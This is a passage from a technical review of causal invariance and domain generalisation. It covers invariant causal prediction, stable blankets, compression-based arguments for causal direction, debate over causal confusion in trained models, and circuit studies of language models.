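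Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect sign of a bad benchmark. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that on Coloured MNIST the relation between the two accuracies was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, it was negative for models that fitted the training data completely but positive for models whose training was stopped earlier. So the direction of the relation depends on label noise and training as well as on the features.

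*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that even benchmarks that do contain spurious correlations often give conflicting results about which method is best, and that only a few methods do well across different tasks. Similarly, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that question-answering test datasets differed greatly in how well they revealed models' reliance on known shortcuts.

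### Broader data and pretrained models

Broader training data can reduce a predictor's reliance on a spurious feature, even without an invariance penalty. If the hospital learner pools equal numbers of patients from A, B and C, Z agrees with Y only 63% of the time. Including one hospital with a bad laboratory is enough to make the best pooled predictor follow X whenever X and Z disagree, so it is right 80% of the time in every hospital.

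More hospitals like A and B would not have this effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a comparable test on Coloured MNIST, in which the benefit of adding a training environment depended on how colour was related to the label there. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the typical level when the added environment had the usual relation, but the two levels were close when the relation was reversed.

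Models that learn from many prediction tasks may benefit from a greater variety of tasks, even when the underlying data stays the same. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models trained this way to make predictions on unfamiliar tables. The researchers created each task by choosing one column as the target and some of the others as features, so a table with ten columns gives more than 5,000 tasks. They kept the tables fixed and increased the number of tasks from five to tens of thousands. For every training dataset, performance on new tables rose from barely better than chance to good.

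The number of tasks mattered more than the amount of data, which supports the case for variety. But a model that works on new tables may still fail when the relation between a feature and the outcome reverses. If its only labelled examples came from hospital A, it could learn very general methods for finding predictive columns and still rely on the laboratory result in hospital C.

Large pretrained models also make it harder to tell what counts as a new environment. If a network was pretrained on millions of sketches, the sketches withheld for testing in PACS are not an unfamiliar kind of image. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained networks can contain information about the test data. Because datasets like PACS are too small to train a network from scratch, it suggests starting from networks pretrained without human labels to reduce this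 leak.

### How things stand in 2026

Both sides now accept much of the other's evidence. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work on causal methods, but in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* they agree that pooled training often beats these methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the invariant features usually cannot be identified from the training environments, and because even the right invariant features may predict weakly in the environment of interest.

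They therefore study a learner that has plenty of old data and a few labelled cases from the new environment. Partial causal knowledge gives it a short list of candidate predictors. In their skin cancer example, a doctor knows two causes and two symptoms. One symptom's relation to the disease varies with skin tone, and the other's may or may not be stable. The candidates are a model that uses only the causes and a model that also uses the possibly stable symptom. The learner fits both to the old data and uses the new cases to decide how to combine them.

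For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many new cases this takes. If the best candidate's average squared error is lower than that of the others by Δ, the number required is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) / Δ

The old data must be plentiful, and the distribution of the features must not change too much. With fewer new cases, no method can reliably use the list. Learning from the new environment alone takes about d/ε cases to come within ε of the lowest possible error with d features. Under favourable conditions, using the candidates reduces this to about d. For 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is 20 cases instead of 2,000, ignoring constants.

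Large shifts make the candidate predictors easier to distinguish. The gap in squared error between the invariant predictor and the predictor pooled over A and B is about six times as large in hospital C as in hospital B. If the same rule held for these predictors, choosing between them would take about six times as many labelled patients in B as in C. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful where pooled training fails badly, and it is also easiest to use there.

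### An experiment to separate the two views

A decisive test would need a documented change in a non-causal relation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt mention a suitable task, predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system. A new system can change how staff record patients' conditions without changing what causes their deaths.

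Researchers could run the experiment as follows:

1. Collect records from many hospitals that changed systems at different times. Measure the known causes of death as completely as possible, and check that their joint relation to death is the same before and after the change in some of the hospitals.
2. Reserve other hospitals for testing, and make sure that no pretrained model has seen their records.
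3. Train a causal model, a pooled model with every feature, anchor regression with several values of γ, and a large pretrained model. Choose all settings without the test hospitals.
4. Increase the number of training hospitals in two ways, first using only records from the old system and then including some from the new one.
5. Report the error separately for each test hospital and each major group of patients.

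If breadth alone is enough, the models with every feature should catch up with the causal model under the new system as the number of hospitals grows, even when all their training records come from the old system. If the defenders of invariance are right, the gap should persist until the training data include the change. The models with every feature might also outperform the causal model from the start, which would mean that harmful shifts are less of a problem in this setting than the critics of current benchmarks suppose.

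## When stable predictions and causes come apart

Defenders of causal prediction often identify causes by looking for relations that stay the same across environments. This method can mistake an effect of the target for a cause, because the effect's relation to the target can be as stable as any cause's in every environment observed so far. It can also miss a direct cause whose relation to the target changes.

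### An effect that passes the test

Suppose the laboratories in hospitals A and B are equally careful, so that Z agrees with Y for 90% of patients in both. Exposure still differs (50% in A and 30% in B), and X still agrees with Y for 80% of patients. The table shows which subsets have a stable relation to illness and how often the best guess from each stable subset is right.

| Subset | Probability compared | A | B | Result | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy in C |
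|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.38 | fails | | |
| Z | P(Y = 1) when Z = 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | fails | | |
| X | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | passes | 80% | 80% |
| X and Z | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 and Z = 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | passes | 90% | 10% |

As in the earlier example with equally accurate laboratories, X passes both alone and with Z, so invariant causal prediction still returns only X. In Peters and colleagues' terms, X is an identifiable causal predictor because it appears in every passing subset, and Z is only a plausible one because it appears in at least one but not all.

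A learner designed to predict accurately does not have this protection. If it picks the most accurate subset that passed, as the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does, it uses both variables and follows Z whenever they disagree. Its average squared error is 0.07 in A and B but 0.52 in C, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a probability of one half for everyone.

Data from more environments might reveal the problem, but more patients from A and B would not, because the relation is the same in both. As long as the direct causes keep passing the invariance test, a new environment can only eliminate other subsets of predictors, so the list of identifiable predictors can grow but not shrink.

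### Stable blankets

Using a stable effect is a mistake only if its mechanism later changes. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, deliberately keep effects that no intervention disturbs. They assume that no intervention acts directly on the target, and they define a set of predictors called the stable blanket:

1. Remove every direct effect of the target that an intervention acts on directly, along with everything further downstream from it.
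2. From the variables that remain, take the smallest set that leaves the others with no further information about the target.

The stable blanket contains the target's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Pfister and colleagues prove that the average of the target given the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and that no other set with this property gives predictions with a lower average squared error. If there are no interventions, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If interventions act on every variable except the target, it contains only the direct causes.

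In a variant of their example with real-valued variables, exposure X has variance 1, and illness severity Y is X plus noise of variance 1. Body temperature T and a laboratory reading Z are each Y plus noise of variance 1, but some laboratories also add a constant shift to Z. The table below gives the average squared error of least-squares predictions fitted where the shift is zero.

| Predictors | No shift | Shift of 3 |
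|---|---|---|
| X (the cause) | 1 | 1 |
| X and T (the stable blanket) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X, T and Z | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Temperature does not cause the illness, yet including it halves the error in every laboratory's data.

Every direct cause of the target belongs to the stable blanket, so a variable that is in the Markov blanket but outside the stable one must be an effect of the target or another cause of such an effect. If no intervention acts on the target, an unstable predictor of this kind cannot be a direct cause, but a stable predictor may or may not be one.

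Pfister and colleagues estimate the stable blanket's predictions without knowing the causal graph. They fit a regression to each subset of predictors, score it for stability and accuracy, and average the regressions that do well on both. They applied this method to 3,939 liver proteins, with 315 observations from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets. The target was a protein involved in making cholesterol. Many of the proteins the method selected belonged to the target's biological pathway or an adjacent one, and the method sorted them by whether their relation to the target depended on diet. Pathway membership does not show causal direction, so this result is better evidence that the method finds related proteins than that it separates causes from effects.

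The method needs training environments that reveal every relevant intervention. If the laboratories in A and B are equally careful, the data indicate a stable blanket of X and Z. But the correct blanket is X alone if the predictor must also work in hospital C.

Pfister and colleagues also prove that, in linear models, pooled least squares gives less weight to variables outside the stable blanket as the interventions in the training data become stronger, with the weight approaching zero. If the training interventions are weaker than those in a new environment, the pooled predictor can do badly there.

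### Targets that cause their features

Sometimes every available feature is an effect of the target. A predictor that used only direct causes would then have no features to use and would have to make the same prediction for every case. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, avoid this by assuming that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden variable that influences both the target and some other cause of the features. Most related work instead allows interventions on anything except the target, so any effect might become unreliable.

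Suppose the task is to detect a lung disease from X-rays. The disease causes shadows on the image. Patients who arrive as emergencies are more likely to have the disease, and staff are more likely to scan them with a portable machine, which leaves a mark in the corner of the image. The mark therefore helps to predict the disease in a hospital with both emergency and other patients, but not in one with only emergency patients. The shadows are useful in both hospitals, although they are an effect of the disease rather than a cause.

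Restricting the possible changes in this way makes more predictors invariant. If the disease is equally common in all environments, the best predictor among those the machine type cannot influence is the same everywhere. If the disease is more common in some environments, then by Bayes' rule the probability of disease given the shadows also varies. The same happens with Z in the first table. The laboratories in A and B are equally accurate, but a patient with a positive result is ill with probability 0.90 in A and 0.85 in B, because fewer patients in B are ill. Jiang and Veitch expect that ignoring the mark will still help in such cases.

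Jiang and Veitch train their learner without data on which machine took each image. It learns one function, g, whose contribution to the prediction is the same in all environments, and another, h, whose contribution is reweighted in each one. Under their causal graph, the shadows and the mark are independent among patients with the same disease status, so the training penalises any dependence between g and h among images with the same label. In a new hospital, a few labelled images are enough to refit the weights.

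The graph implies the independence condition, but other pairs of functions can also satisfy it, so the method might not separate the stable features from the unstable ones. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge this and rely on experiments with synthetic and real data, in which they report good robustness and fast adaptation.

### Causes whose relation to the target changes

A direct cause fails the stability test if an intervention changes the target's mechanism. Suppose hospital B starts giving a drug that lowers the risk of illness after exposure from 80% to 40%. Exposure still causes illness there, but P(Y | X) differs between hospitals A and B. No subset of predictors passes the test, so invariant causal prediction identifies no causes.

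If such interventions are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test. The user assumes that interventions on the target occurred in at most V environments, without knowing which. A subset passes if its relation to the target is stable across all but V environments. With ten hospitals and V = 2, this requires checking 45 groups of eight hospitals for each subset. The weaker test also accepts more subsets, which tends to leave fewer variables in the output.

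Hidden common causes can make a constant causal effect look unstable. Let H be a patient's general frailty, with variance 1. Let X equal H plus noise, and let Y equal X + H plus noise of variance 1. Raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit. But a regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.5 if the noise in X has variance 1, and 1.25 if it has variance 3. The slope is smaller in the second case because X is weaker evidence about frailty when it contains more noise.

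Peters and colleagues show that the causal effect can still be found if H has the same distribution in every environment. They look for a coefficient γ that gives Y − γX the same distribution everywhere, even if that difference is related to X, rather than comparing regressions. In the example, γ = 1 leaves only H and the noise in Y, which have the same distribution in every environment. Any other value also leaves some of the noise in X, which varies more in some environments than in others. With many predictors, this search is much harder than ordinary regression because the time needed to test a grid of possible coefficients grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

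Unmeasured direct causes can also make a relation unstable, as in the earlier example of towns with different vaccination rates. But Peters and colleagues show that the relation stays stable if the unmeasured causes are independent of the measured ones and have the same distribution in every environment, because they then act as part of the noise. If a fifth of people were vaccinated in every town, exposure would pass the test even though vaccination was unmeasured.

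When the measured direct causes fail the test, a different subset may pass. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are less likely to get vaccinated, and the data include distance but not vaccination. Exposure, the measured direct cause of illness, fails alone, but exposure and distance together can pass. The method would then report distance as a cause, although it affects illness only indirectly, through vaccination. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, such errors are limited to indirect causes, and the probability that the output includes an effect of the target is no greater than the significance level.

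### Can mechanisms change separately?

The definition of an intervention requires that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, a property philosophers call modularity. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that many causal systems lack it. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes air and fuel. The shape of its chamber helps determine several relations between air flow, pressure and fuel flow. Reshaping the chamber to change one of these relations changes others too, but each of them is still causal.

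Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend modularity as part of what it means for mechanisms to be distinct. They argue that if one relation cannot be changed, even in principle, without changing another, then both belong to a single mechanism, and a model with a separate equation for each misrepresents the system. The change does not have to be possible in practice.

The reply defends the concept of a mechanism, but it does not help a researcher if the mechanisms never change separately in the data. Suppose the laboratory test detects antibodies, and the strength of a patient's immune response affects both the risk of illness after exposure and the test result. Hospitals with older patients would differ from other hospitals in both P(Y | X) and P(Z | Y). The cause and the effect would both fail the stability test, so it could not distinguish them. Hausman and Woodward could answer that the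 model should include immune response as a variable, but that would solve the problem only if the hospitals had measured it.

### Learned variables

A learner that starts from pixels has to construct its variables before it can identify which of them are causes. Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024) ask in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* whether invariance can guide this construction. In their model, hidden variables influence a target. The learner observes the target and an unknown function of the hidden variables, such as an image, that contains enough information to recover them. Interventions can set any hidden variable to any value but never act on the target.

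Bing and colleagues prove that only one function from images to predictions has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all these interventions, and that this function recovers the hidden variables and applies the target's true mechanism to them. However, a learner can compute the same function by transforming the hidden variables in any reversible way and undoing the transformation when it predicts. The criterion therefore does not identify the hidden variables, even if their order and scale do not matter (Theorem 1).

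A learner can make stable predictions without identifying the causes, even if the mechanism is linear. Suppose Y = V1 + V2 plus noise, where V1 and V2 are hidden. A learner could compute W1 = V1 + V2 and W2 = (V1 − V2)³, and predict Y as W1. These predictions would be right on average under every intervention on V1 and V2, but neither W1 nor W2 corresponds to a cause. Bing and colleagues prove that a linear mechanism constrains only one dimension of the representation, however many it has.

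These results assume unlimited data and every possible intervention, so a learner with a few real environments is in a worse position. The results matter less if the only aim is robust prediction, because W1 is enough for that. But an invariant prediction does not show that a network has represented the separate causes, and W1 cannot be used to predict the effect of changing V1 alone.

Other methods do identify hidden variables. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many of them succeed because they use information about which observations have something in common, whether or not the reason is causal. For example, if a method is given two photographs of the same cow from different angles and they are marked as a pair, it can look for the information that stays the same, which describes the cow and not the viewpoint.

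Yao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover a shared group of hidden variables if its representation keeps all the information about them and preserves the known similarity. The variables within the group may still be mixed together. The learner generally cannot recover variables that are not part of any known similarity. Yao and colleagues report that 30 existing identification results are special cases of their framework.

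Yao and colleagues devised a change they call a "nintervention" to separate invariance from causation. In a chain of three variables, the middle one gets a new distribution, but the last still depends on the middle one's old value. This makes no sense as an intervention, since it removes the middle variable's effect, but it does keep some distributions the same while changing another. They use it to argue that methods designed for interventional data need only this pattern of invariance. They add that recovering the causal graph, as opposed to the variables, requires further causal assumptions.

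Invariance can be useful even without a full set of causal variables. Yao and colleagues analysed videos of ants in groups of three to estimate how exposure to a chemical affected grooming. They trained a network to recognise grooming and penalised differences in its error between experiments. In one version of the test, the penalty reduced the average relative bias of the estimated effect from 100% to 20%, but too large a penalty made the network's predictions worse.

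*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) reports that a learner can recover the whole graph among hidden variables if their mechanisms change in sufficiently varied ways and noise enters additively. Each learned variable may still mix the true variable with some of its direct causes, but only those that also directly cause all its effects. In a chain X → Y → Z, the learned Z could include some of Y, because Z has no effects that Y would also need to cause, but the learned Y could not include X, because X does not directly cause Z.

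### Identifying a graph from two extra environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026) make a much more optimistic claim in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*. They prove that an ordinary environment and two others can be enough to identify an entire causal graph, regardless of the number of variables or the form of the functions. This does not contradict Bing and colleagues, because the learner here observes the causal variables themselves.

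The functions that connect causes to effects must be the same in all three environments, while the distributions of the noise terms change. The proof uses the slope of the log probability density, which is how fast the logarithm of the density changes as one variable increases and the others stay fixed. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each variable, subtract the slope in each extra environment from the slope in the ordinary one. This gives two differences.
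2. Divide the first difference by the second.
3. Find a variable whose ratio is independent of all the other variables. This variable has no effects in the graph.
4. Remove it and repeat, which gives a causal order. The order and the conditional independences in the data then determine the graph.

If a variable has no effects, both of its differences contain the same factor, which comes from its function. Dividing one difference by the other cancels this factor and leaves a ratio that depends only on the variable's own noise. If the variable has effects, the ratio also depends on their noise terms.

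A linear Gaussian example shows the calculation. Let Y = X + U, where X and the noise U both have mean zero and variance 1 in the ordinary environment. Data from that environment alone could not show which variable is the cause. In the first extra environment, X has variance 2 and U has variance 4, and in the second these values are swapped. The ratios are:

| Variable | First difference | Second difference | Ratio |
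|---|---|---|---|
| Y | −0.75U | −0.5U | 1.5 |
| X | 0.75U − 0.5X | 0.5U − 0.75X | (3U − 2X) / (2U − 3X) |

Y must be the effect, because the ratio for Y is constant and therefore independent of X, while the ratio for X varies and is related to Y.

The calculation would fail if the first extra environment doubled both variances and the second quadrupled them, because both ratios would be 2/3. A model in which Y causes X would also have the same function in all three environments, so the data could not determine the direction. Montagna and Locatello rule out such coincidences by assumption, and show that they almost never occur exactly in a broad class of models. If the environments came close to such a coincidence, determining the direction would presumably require a lot of data.

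The other assumptions are more restrictive:

- **Every noise term must change.** Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that this is a strong requirement for large graphs. The data can reveal that some noise terms did not change, but how much of the graph is then identifiable is an open question.
- **The observed variables must determine the noise.** This excludes the binary hospital example, because knowing that an exposed patient is ill does not reveal the exact value of the noise.
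- **The functions must not change.** A new environment cannot cut a variable off from its causes or alter how it responds to them.
- **There must be no hidden common causes, biased selection of cases or feedback loops.** The conditional independences in the data must also reflect the graph, without exact cancellations.

The requirement that all the noise changes between environments includes the target's noise. But the test in invariant causal prediction relies on the target's noise having the same distribution in every environment, so data that suit one method can violate the assumptions of the other.

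Montagna and Locatello tested their method only on simulated data, with 3,000 samples per environment. The causal order it inferred was inconsistent with about 10% of the arrows in graphs of three variables and about 30% in graphs of 20. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order, but the simulated systems cannot be identified from a single environment. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and leave practical methods to future work.

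### Environments that would settle a case

Which environments are informative depends on what is in doubt. In the hospital example, these comparisons would help:

| Question | Comparison | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Is Z a cause of Y or a stable effect? | One hospital before and after it changes its test kit | P(Y given X and Z) changes if Z is an effect and stays the same if Z is a cause |
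| Is X a cause of Y? | Periods with different exposure for reasons unrelated to illness | Every subset without X fails, while X passes |
| Does a hidden variable affect both X and Y? | Patients whose exposure was randomised, and similar patients whose exposure was not | P(Y given X) differs between the two groups |
| Does an unrecorded factor alter the effect of X? | Hospitals that differ in that factor and have started to record it | The relation becomes stable once the factor is included |

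Each comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. For instance, if the hospital introduced a new treatment when it changed its test kit, P(Y | X, Z) could change even if Z were a cause.

Researchers could answer the question about Z by observing one change of test kit, but not by adding ten more hospitals with 90% accurate laboratories. They can also look for such changes in existing data by dividing it into smaller environments, such as months instead of years. Peters and colleagues point out that this can make more causes identifiable but leaves fewer cases in each environment, so real differences are harder to detect. They suggest either choosing the division in advance or trying several and using a stricter significance level for each.

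## Whether the shortest description follows the direction of causation

A stable relation can run from an effect to its cause, and so can the shortest description of a set of environments. For example, medical researchers often run case-control studies, in which they recruit set numbers of ill and healthy people, then ask them about past exposure. Exposure X causes illness Y, but the researchers select people by Y.

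Suppose ten such studies recruit from one population. Half its members are exposed, and 80% of exposed people and 20% of the others become ill. The studies differ only in the share of ill people they recruit. Three of them might look like this:

| Ill people recruited | P(X = 1) | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | P(Y = 1) when X = 0 | P(X = 1) when Y = 1 | P(X = 1) when Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
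| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The researchers decide how many ill people to include but not which ones, so P(X | Y) is the same in every study, while P(X) and P(Y | X) both vary. Describing all ten studies in the causal order takes 30 numbers, 10 for P(X) and 20 for P(Y | X). The reversed order takes only 12, with 10 for P(Y) and 2 for P(X | Y). If each study has 1,024 people, these numbers take 150 bits in the causal order and about 63 in the reversed order. The 87-bit margin is the same as for the ten hospitals, but here it favours the wrong direction.

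More studies of this kind make the wrong causal direction look better supported, because each study adds three numbers to the causal description and only one to the reversed description. Janzing and Schölkopf's condition does not reveal the error either, since they suspect biased selection when no graph satisfies the condition, and here the graph Y → X satisfies it.

Invariant causal prediction makes the same mistake if a researcher takes exposure (X) as the target. P(X) varies between the studies but P(X | Y) does not, so the method reports illness (Y) as a cause of exposure. Peters and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the variable separating the environments is not an effect of the target. These studies break that rule because recruitment depends on illness, which depends on exposure. But a researcher cannot tell from the ten datasets that the rule is broken without knowing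 how people were recruited.

### What stays fixed in the sample

Recruiting people by illness changes who enters the data, but it isn't an intervention on illness, because exposure still causes illness at the same rates in the population. In the data, however, it looks exactly like an intervention on illness, the first variable in the chain Y → X.

A collection can also mix both kinds of variation. Suppose some of the ten datasets are case-control studies and the others are random samples from towns with different exposure rates. P(X | Y) is the same in all the studies, and P(Y | X) is the same in all the towns. With s studies and t towns (at least one of each), the causal order needs 12 + 2s numbers and the reversed order needs 12 + 2t. For six studies and four towns, the causal order needs 24 numbers and the reversed order needs 20. Which order gives the shorter description depends on which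 kind of variation is more common in the collection.

The shortest description therefore captures whatever stays the same across the available environments. Those stable parts are causal mechanisms only if the environments differ as they would under interventions on separate mechanisms. Across the ten case-control studies, for example, illness predicts exposure in the same way in every study but does not cause it.

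### The choice of language

These counts are for a language that represents each conditional distribution as a table. Another language could describe P(Y | X) by the log odds of illness without exposure and the amount that exposure adds to them. That amount is the same in all the case-control studies, so a description in the causal order needs 21 numbers instead of 30.

A third language has no arrows. It describes how much the log probability of a record changes if X is 1, if Y is 1, and if both are 1. The next table gives the number of parameters in each language for ten environments.

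| What varies | Tables, X → Y | Tables, Y → X | Log odds, X → Y | Log odds, Y → X | No arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 12 | 30 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Share of ill people recruited | 30 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 12 |

In both rows, the language without arrows saves as much as the better of the two orders, so a sender can use it without making any claim about the direction of causation and lose none of the saving.

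The causal order still gives a shorter description in the longer chain of exposure, illness and laboratory result. When exposure and the laboratories vary between ten hospitals, the causal order needs 32 numbers, while the language without arrows and the reversed chain in log odds each need 41. Changing a laboratory's error rates alters one mechanism in the causal chain but three kinds of term in the language without arrows. So the case for causal order does not rest entirely on the use of tables, though the size of the advantage depends on the language.

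Kolmogorov complexity is meant to remove this dependence, since the choice of language changes it by at most a constant. In the proof that Liang and colleagues reproduce, the constant comes from the length of a program that lets a machine running one language interpret descriptions written in another. That length does not depend on the data.

Such a constant is negligible for data that take millions of bits, but the two causal directions differ by only 87 bits. If the programs for translating between two languages, one each way, total 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary code, changing the language could reverse that difference. Janzing and Schölkopf's equation also holds only up to a constant, so the information shared by the factors in the reversed order counts against that order only if it exceeds the constant.

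Adding patients would barely increase the difference, because it grows with the logarithm of their number. With ten hospitals, each would need more than 10^33 patients for the difference to reach 1,000 bits. Each additional hospital would add about 10 bits, so roughly 100 hospitals would be enough, as long as exposure and laboratory accuracy kept varying across hospitals and the mechanism of illness stayed the same.

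The theory allows very biased languages. Liang and colleagues mention that a universal machine can assign a length of 1 to a program that takes five states to write out. Similarly, a language could give the reversed description of the ten hospitals a one-bit name, which would make it the shortest description. Nobody would choose that language without already having the answer in mind, but excluding it requires a judgement about which languages are reasonable.

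For the computable codes that researchers use in practice, no constant bounds the disagreement. Liang and colleagues conjecture that a good code should rank distributions in roughly the same order as a universal machine. The aim is sensible, but no algorithm can compute the universal ranking in general, and different universal machines can rank short descriptions differently.

### A property of the program

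Liang and colleagues accept this dependence. They describe algorithmic causality as a property of the selected program and the selection method, not of the data distribution. They consider the true graph ill-defined in their setting. They also place algorithmic causality on the lowest level of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which covers associations. The higher levels cover the effects of interventions and what would have happened under different circumstances.

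Liang and colleagues defend this approach by pointing out that methods for identifying the true graph also depend on prior choices. To distinguish between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, a researcher must exclude some models in advance, for example by assuming that no intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. Liang and colleagues regard this as a subjective choice that may exclude the true model. A coding language, by contrast, can leave every distribution available and only make some longer to describe. They add that modern machine learning has succeeded because it selects models from an unrestricted class.

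No method can infer causal direction from data alone. An assumption about interventions is a claim about the world, so other evidence can sometimes show that it is false, and if it is true, a theorem may guarantee the correct graph. Choosing a coding language provides no such guarantee, because a language is neither true nor false. A researcher could add the claim that real mechanisms tend to have short descriptions in the chosen language. That claim would also be about the world, and it would need support from cases where experiments have already established the causal direction.

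If a town prevented exposure in a random half of its population and illness fell in that half, this would be strong evidence that exposure causes illness. It would not contradict the claim that the shortest program for the ten case-control studies calculates exposure from illness, because that claim is only about the program.

Liang and colleagues also ask how humans and animals could have reliable causal knowledge if it required unrealistic assumptions. Compression may be part of the answer, but humans and animals can also act and observe the results, which a program that compresses a fixed dataset cannot do.

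### Shorts and ice cream

Ordinary training favours short models less strongly than these coding schemes do, because its measure of error does not include the model's length. A network's fixed size limits how much it can store, but within that limit training does not necessarily favour a network that stores a mechanism once over one that stores it ten times.

Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued in 2022 that pooled training leaves models causally confused, meaning mistaken about what causes what, and that larger and more varied datasets do not fix this. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, but the model's data include only their clothes and purchases. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream if it is sunny and 25% if it is not.

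The overall rate among people in shorts then depends on how often it is sunny when they wear them. (Kirk and Krueger's formula uses how often it is sunny in general, a slip that does not affect the argument.) If it is sunny 90% of the time when people wear shorts in one town and 40% in another, the rates are 84% and 51%. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns would predict 67%, which is wrong for both. Adding data from the town where the model will be used does not fully correct the prediction, because the other town's data still affect the average. Kirk and Krueger conclude that pooled training can never remove the confusion unless the data include environment labels or the missing variable.

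With a label for each town, the model could learn two correct rates, but it might still advise an ice cream seller to hand out shorts. Kirk and Krueger think that wearing shorts probably has little effect on the desire for ice cream, and may even reduce it by keeping people cooler. A model that represented this effect would not predict sales well from clothing, but would give better advice. They are mainly concerned with models that learn to predict from fixed data and then have to act.

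They were unsure whether later training would correct the problem. More training of the same kind in a new environment might only teach the model that environment's spurious correlations. Training in which the model acts and sees the results would provide better evidence, but they expected such data to be expensive to collect.

### Three replies

One participant in the discussion that followed argued that compression would remove the confusion, because causal mistakes are shallow patterns that compress data poorly. On this view, as models grow and compress better, fewer strategies can match their compression, but the true causal structure remains one of those that can.

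This reply assumes that the true structure always gives one of the shortest descriptions, which is false for the case-control studies. Keeping a shallow pattern and storing its exceptions may also take fewer bits than representing the true structure, as in the five-bit correction for hospital C. Another participant expected models to learn both causal relations and spurious correlations and to use each where it reduces the error, which better matches the training objective.

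Dittrich and Kinne make a related claim. They would revise or reject it if models that compress more efficiently, relative to their size and computation, systematically failed to be more robust under controlled changes to the environment. The case-control example suggests that these changes should include biased selection as well as interventions.

A second reply is that networks can infer variables that nobody recorded. In the discussion thread *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, where "OOD" means unlike the training data, a critic suggests that a network could infer a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. This can work well for prediction. Suppose the model is given five clues to the weather. Each is right 90% of the time in both towns and, once the weather is known, is independent of the other clues and of clothing. At least four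 clues agree in about 92% of cases. In those cases, the best predictions for people in shorts differ between the towns by less than one percentage point, compared with about 33 points without the clues.

The response in the thread is that a network can infer hidden variables but cannot determine which inferences are correct without environment labels or data from interventions. This objection is too strong for prediction, where a good summary of the weather is enough, but it is serious when the model has to act. The graph in which sun causes both shorts and ice cream is Markov equivalent to a chain in which shorts cause sun and sun causes ice cream. Data on these three variables from one environment cannot distinguish the two graphs, but only the first implies that handing out shorts will not increase ice cream sales.

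The critic also notes that Gregor Mendel inferred that hereditary factors existed long before anyone could alter them. The response is that Mendel could not have discovered them without intervening. Both points are fair, since he could not edit genes but did choose which plants to cross.

The third reply applies specifically to language models. Their training text includes explicit statements that the moon causes tides and that correlation is not causation, as well as the results of experiments. A model that predicts such text well may therefore encode the fact that wearing shorts does not cause sunshine, even though clothing and weather records alone would not show it. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments.

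One of the two original proponents agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that this would require some causal reasoning. He doubted that the reasoning would be robust, and considered it an open question when a network uses knowledge stated in its training text to make other predictions. Liang and colleagues are similarly concerned that a model's apparent causal knowledge could be mostly repetition. Richens and Everitt's theorems do not resolve this question, because they assume an agent that already copes well with interventions.

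The third reply is the most convincing because it draws on a source of causal information that the shorts example leaves out. It also implies that the direction of the causal arrows comes from the text rather than from compression. Kirk and Krueger's argument still applies where the text omits that direction or states it incorrectly.

### Do language models reuse mechanisms?

If a model stores a mechanism once and uses it in many contexts, damaging the part of the network that stores it should harm performance in all those contexts and leave unrelated abilities intact. Researchers have begun to test for this reuse by looking for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The main components of a language model are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Each MLP block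 contains thousands of neurons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with roughly two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take 1,000 examples of a task and pair each with a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer.
2. Estimate how much each component contributes to the difference between the answers, and keep the top 10% for each example.
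3. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these selections.
4. Set the circuit's activity to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. Compare this with the loss from disabling the circuits of the other tasks.

They did this with two ways of estimating contributions, and repeated the analysis with individual neurons in place of whole components.

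| Measure | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| The same share for neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling a task's own component circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

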